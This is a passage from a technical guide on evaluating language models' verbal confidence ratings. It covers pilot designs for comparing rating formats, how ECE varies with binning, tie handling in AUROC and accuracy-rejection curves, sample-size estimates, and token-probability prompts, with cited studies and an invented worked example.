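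The gains were smaller for a second model, Gemma 4 E2B. On maths, the acceptable share rose from zero to only 0.7% at a 5% error rate, but reached 37.7% at a 10% error rate. When the researchers trained that model on HotpotQA and tested it on other datasets, the share at a 5% error rate fell from 7.8% to 5.0%. The threshold reward depends on which side of a threshold a rating falls, so it does not ensure that 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right. An operator who needs probabilities should still recalibrate the trained model's numbers.

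## Comparing formats fairly on one model and across families

Many of the gains described so far are small, and many come from experiments that changed several things at once. An operator considering switching formats can run a pilot on the model and the kind of questions they will use. The pilot should change only the way the prompt asks for confidence, and it needs enough wrong answers to reveal a real difference.

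### Running a pilot

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble the ones in deployment. Have the model answer each question once, grade the answers, and keep both answers and grades fixed.
2. In separate calls, show the model its own answer and ask for its confidence in each format. Keep the rest of the prompt the same.
3. For each format, count the replies with no readable rating or with one outside the scale. Compare the formats only on answers that have a valid rating in all of them.
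4. If the deployed system will ask for the answer and the rating in one reply, run each format that way too and check that accuracy hasn't changed.
5. Divide the questions at random into two halves. Set thresholds and fit any recalibration on one half, and compare the formats on the other.
6. Resample the test questions with replacement several thousand times and recompute the difference between two formats each time. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval to report.

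Freezing a model's answers seems to have little effect on its confidence ratings. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets. When a model's own answer was put back into its turn and it wrote only the probability, average confidence changed by at most 2.2 percentage points for any model and question set, and 97% of the individual ratings stayed the same. Ratings fall when the answer appears to come from the user, so it should stay in the model's turn.

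The grades need checking as well. Ghosh and colleagues had a person review 200 automatic grades and found five mistakes, all correct maths answers that the program had rejected because of their formatting. The grading rule can matter far more. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with a reference answer, instead of also accepting answers that contained it or were part of it, accuracy fell from 49% to 39%.

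Step 3 guards against comparing formats on different questions. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) computes accuracy over all replies but confidence measures only over replies with a valid rating. This is reasonable for describing one method, but two formats may fail on different questions. In Kim and Kang's test of a 0–100 scale, Llama 3 8B often left out the label that marked the rating, and only 26% of its replies passed their filter, against at least 99% for the other four models. Ghosh and colleagues' results show how much the choice of questions can matter. When they scored each signal on every question it covered, ECE was 0.036 for verbal labels and 0.043 for agreement among samples. On the 842 questions that had all of their signals, the values were 0.037 and 0.070.

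Step 4 would have revealed the problem in Cacioli's trivia study, where accuracy fell below 5% for most models under the ten-class prompt.

### Why ECE moves with the bins

*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), another account of the thirteen-scale experiment, reports how ECE changes with the number of equal-width bins. For GPT-5.2's ratings on MMLU, ECE on the 0–100 scale was 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. On the 0–20 scale it was 0.051, 0.054 and 0.058, so the 0–20 scale had the lower ECE each time, but the gap grew with the number of bins. Part of the increase in ECE is arithmetic, since going from ten bins to 20 splits every bin in two, which can never lower ECE.

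The number of bins can also determine whether two signals look equally well calibrated. In Ghosh and colleagues' matched comparison, verbal labels and a classifier trained on the model's internal activity had nearly equal ECEs with ten bins (0.033 and 0.034). With 15 bins, the ECEs were 0.037 and 0.050.

In the first section's hundred answers, 76 of the 90 rated 95 were correct, as were 4 of the 10 rated 80. Both ratings are too high, so ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, 0.135, however the evaluator bins the answers. The choice of bins matters when some ratings are too high and others too low. If 71 of the answers rated 95 and 9 of those rated 80 had been correct, ECE would be 0.155 with the two ratings in separate bins and 0.135 with both in one.

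The treatment of bin edges can move many answers from one bin to another. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* puts a rating of exactly 90 in the bin below 0.9, while Kim and Kang put it in the bin above. This changes which answers the 90s are averaged with, which matters for models that give 90 more often than any other number, as the Llama 4 models do.

Using each distinct rating as its own group avoids these choices but worsens the bias in ECE estimates that *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes. The bias arises because accuracy in a small group differs from its true value by chance, and ECE counts every gap as positive. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and rates all 100 of its answers 80. Chance alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.03. If another format spreads the same answers over ten slightly different values, with ten answers at each, the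 expected ECE is about 0.10 even if every value is exactly right. The format that uses more of the scale looks worse only because its groups are smaller. The Brier score needs no groups, so it is a safer measure of error when formats differ in how many values they produce.

### Lines, steps and ties

Tied confidence ratings leave most of an accuracy-rejection curve undefined. With the hundred answers, an operator can keep everything (80% accuracy), discard the ten answers rated 80 (84.4%), or discard everything, where accuracy is 100% by convention. Between the last two points, a straight line rises from 84.4% to 100%, while a step function stays at 84.4% until every answer is discarded.

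For comparison, suppose another format sorts the same answers into four levels. From highest to lowest confidence, the levels hold 30 answers (28 correct), 30 (25 correct), 20 (15 correct) and 20 (12 correct). The table gives the area under the curve for each way of handling ties.

| Ratings | AUROC | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Area, ties in random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 for every answer | 0.500 | 0.900 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
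| 95 or 80 | 0.625 | 0.912 | 0.840 | 0.842 |
| Four levels | 0.703 | 0.901 | 0.875 | 0.888 |

With straight lines, the two-value ratings do better than the more informative four-level ones, and a constant rating of 100 does almost as well as either. Using steps instead of straight lines reverses the order.

The straight line is clearly wrong over the highest-rated group, because discarding some of the 90 answers at random would leave the accuracy of the rest at 84.4% on average. It is roughly right over lower groups, because discarding some of the ten answers rated 80 raises accuracy a little. Steps slightly understate accuracy there. The last column averages over all the orders in which an operator could discard tied answers, as Kim and Kang do for a closely related measure. This is probably the fairest choice for comparing formats.

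The same reversal occurs with real ratings. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence methods on four text-classification datasets. These are their average areas for Qwen3-32B:

| Method | Straight lines | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Written rating | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Rating of the better of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Mean of four written ratings | 0.741 | 0.734 |
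| Probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

Agreement among samples went from best to worst. Four samples allow at most four different values, so the curve has few points and long straight lines between them. The label's probability almost never ties, and the area under its curve didn't change. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreement also fell from first to last of four methods. Merdjanovska and colleagues trace the straight lines in several earlier studies to a general-purpose area function in scikit-learn, a Python library that has no dedicated function for this curve.

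Ties also cause a practical problem. On a set of film reviews, discarding the least confident 23.6% of Qwen's labels gave 97.9% accuracy. The next available threshold discarded 39.7% and gave 98.7%. An operator who needed 98% would have had to discard another 16% of the labels to make up a tenth of a point. With digit weighting, discarding 28.1% was enough.

AUROC can also be computed with either steps or straight lines. Merdjanovska and colleagues write that steps are the default, citing John Muschelli's *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (2019). But Muschelli found that common R, Python and SAS software counts a tie as half, which is equivalent to drawing straight lines. In Stata, one command did the same and another counted ties as nothing, so they returned 0.604 and 0.364 for the same data. Muschelli sees merit in counting ties as nothing, but this would be very misleading when many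 answers share the same rating. The hundred answers would score 0.285 instead of 0.625, and a constant rating would score 0 instead of 0.5.

### How many wrong answers a pilot needs

The precision of an AUROC depends mainly on the rarer outcome, which is usually the wrong answers. James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual approximation in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with m correct and n wrong answers,

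SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (m × n)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). For the hundred answers, with 80 correct, 20 wrong and an AUROC of 0.625, the standard error is about 0.07. The formula ignores ties, and a direct calculation for these two-value ratings gives about 0.05. Either way, the 95% interval extends at least 0.10 in each direction. Digit weighting raised AUROC by 0.009 in the classification tests, and a pilot of this size couldn't detect a gain five times as large.

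Reducing the standard error to 0.02 takes about 220 wrong answers, or 1,100 questions for a model that is right 80% of the time. At 95% accuracy, it takes about 3,400 questions. An operator can use fewer questions by choosing harder ones, but only if the deployed system will face similar questions.

Comparing formats question by question also helps. Both formats rate the same answers, so the effect of an unusually easy or hard set of questions partly cancels out when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. If the errors in the two AUROCs have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 63% of that of a single AUROC. This is why step 6 resamples questions and keeps all the ratings of a question together.

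Trying many formats creates a different risk, which is that the best one may have scored highest by chance. Suppose ten formats are equally good, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.03, and the errors have a correlation of 0.6. The highest-scoring format will still come out about 0.03 above the average. An operator who picks the best of many formats should therefore test it again on new questions.

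### A worked pilot

The following numbers are invented. A model answers 1,000 questions, and the operator uses half for recalibration and half for testing. The test half has 400 correct and 100 wrong answers. The ratings on the two numeric scales are:

| Scale | Rating | Answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 100 | 200 | 174 |
| 0–100 | 95 | 200 | 160 |
| 0–100 | 85 | 100 | 66 |
| 0–20 | 20 | 120 | 110 |
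| 0–20 | 19 | 160 | 134 |
| 0–20 | 18 | 120 | 92 |
| 0–20 | 17 | 100 | 64 |

The operator also compares each answer with 15 others chosen at random, in random order, and converts the choices into scores. A review costs 1 and an error costs 5, so an answer should go to a reviewer if its recalibrated probability is below 0.80. Accepting every answer would cost 500, as would reviewing every answer. Accuracies are nearly the same in the recalibration and test halves.

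| Format | AUROC | Gain over 0–100 (95% interval) | Brier score, recalibrated | Cost of errors and reviews | Rating calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–100 | 0.62 | | 0.155 | 430 | 1 |
| 0–20 | 0.66 | 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.09) | 0.152 | 400 | 1 |
| Paired comparison | 0.71 | 0.09 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.148 | 375 | 15 |

The 0–20 scale may be better than 0–100, but the interval for the gain includes zero. The 0–20 scale requires no extra calls, so the operator could reasonably adopt it or extend the pilot. With four times as many test questions, the interval would be half as wide and would exclude zero if the gain stayed at 0.04.

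Paired comparison separates right from wrong answers better than the 0–100 scale does. Compared with the 0–20 scale, it saves the cost of 25 reviews on 500 questions but needs 7,000 more calls, so it is worthwhile only if one review costs more than about 280 calls. That saving is uncertain because it equals the cost of only five errors. If the operator resamples questions but keeps their scores fixed, the interval for paired comparison will also be somewhat too narrow, because the scores depend on which partners were drawn. Repeating the comparisons with new partners would show how much the scores vary.

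The best and worst Brier scores differ by only 0.007, although the costs differ by 55. Most of each score comes from how often the model is wrong, which is the same for every format, so even a small improvement in Brier score can be worth having.

### Adding token probabilities to the comparison

An operator with access to token probabilities will want to include them in the pilot. Kim and Kang show that the result depends heavily on how the evaluator computes them. They kept each model's answer, stated confidence and grade fixed, and changed only the text placed before the answer when computing its probability. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and question set. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702 whichever text was used.

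| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question and an instruction to give only a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer and the rating | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence looks clearly better than token probability in the first row and worse in the other two. Switching from the bare question to the full prompt changed which signal was better in 13 of the 20 combinations, and in eight of those the 95% intervals excluded zero under both prompts.

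Asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking, changing the AUROC by only −0.002. The instruction to give a short guess made most of the difference, probably because a chatbot given a bare question tends to begin a full sentence, so a one-word answer gets a low probability however sure the model is. When the model chose among lettered options and both prompts told it to answer with a letter, the AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average, and which signal was better never changed.

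In a pilot, it is sensible to read token probabilities with the prompt that the deployed system will use. Recalibration has to use the same prompt. When Kim and Kang fitted the recalibration under one prompt and applied it under another, the Brier score was worse by 0.05 to 0.15 on average.

They also had a model rate answers it didn't write. On trivia, it gave the standard form of a correct answer 11 points more confidence than the first alternative spelling on the dataset's list. Across all the question sets, it gave a correct answer only 5.6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. A pilot that saves effort by having the model rate reference answers or another model's answers would therefore provide little evidence of how well it rates its own.

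### What carries over to other models

The most general finding is that models crowd their ratings onto a few values. This happens in small and large models from every major family tested, though some recent models spread their ratings more. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, the five most common ratings covered 89% to 96% of answers for both Qwen3-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with or without reasoning. Changing the scale to 0–9 raised this share to 99% for both models without reasoning but left the stepped area almost unchanged (0.716 against 0.713 for Qwen, and 0.773 against 0.771 for Claude).

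The effect of context on token probabilities also seems general among chat models. AUROC was higher under the full prompt in all 20 of Kim and Kang's main combinations and in all 16 combinations with larger models, which had up to 72 billion parameters. For base models, it was higher in only nine of 20 combinations, although many of these models' replies were unreadable.

No number format works best in every setting. Decimals did well in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), which asked models how sure they were of their verdicts, reports the best calibration with a 0–100 scale and reasoning that discussed uncertainty.

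A model's size doesn't reliably predict how it will behave. Larger models were more consistent across confidence prompts in Xia and colleagues' tests. But *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own answers and found no steady improvement with size. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than a 1.5-billion one, but a DeepSeek model of about the same size wasn't as reliable. A pilot on one 8-billion-parameter model is therefore weak evidence about another model of that size.

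Further training can change a model's ratings substantially. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence based on how often its sampled answers agreed. The model's ceiling rate fell from 97.7% to 49.8%. The trained model gave a readable rating on 470 of 498 test questions, while a version trained on shuffled confidence values did so on only 66.

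A new model version or any fine-tuning therefore calls for a new pilot, even if the provider keeps the model's name. A change to the confidence prompt, the reasoning setting or the kind of questions also calls for one. Compressing the model's weights may require less testing, since AUROC changed little in Cacioli's test of Llama 3 8B, but the operator should still refit the thresholds.

Between pilots, an operator can rerun about 200 of the questions to look for unannounced changes by the provider. At a ceiling rate of 90%, the standard error is about two percentage points, so a fall to 80% would be obvious. Unreadable replies and large changes in accuracy would show up too. A change in AUROC could easily go unnoticed, because at 80% accuracy only about 40 of the 200 answers would be wrong, and its standard error would be nearly 0.05.
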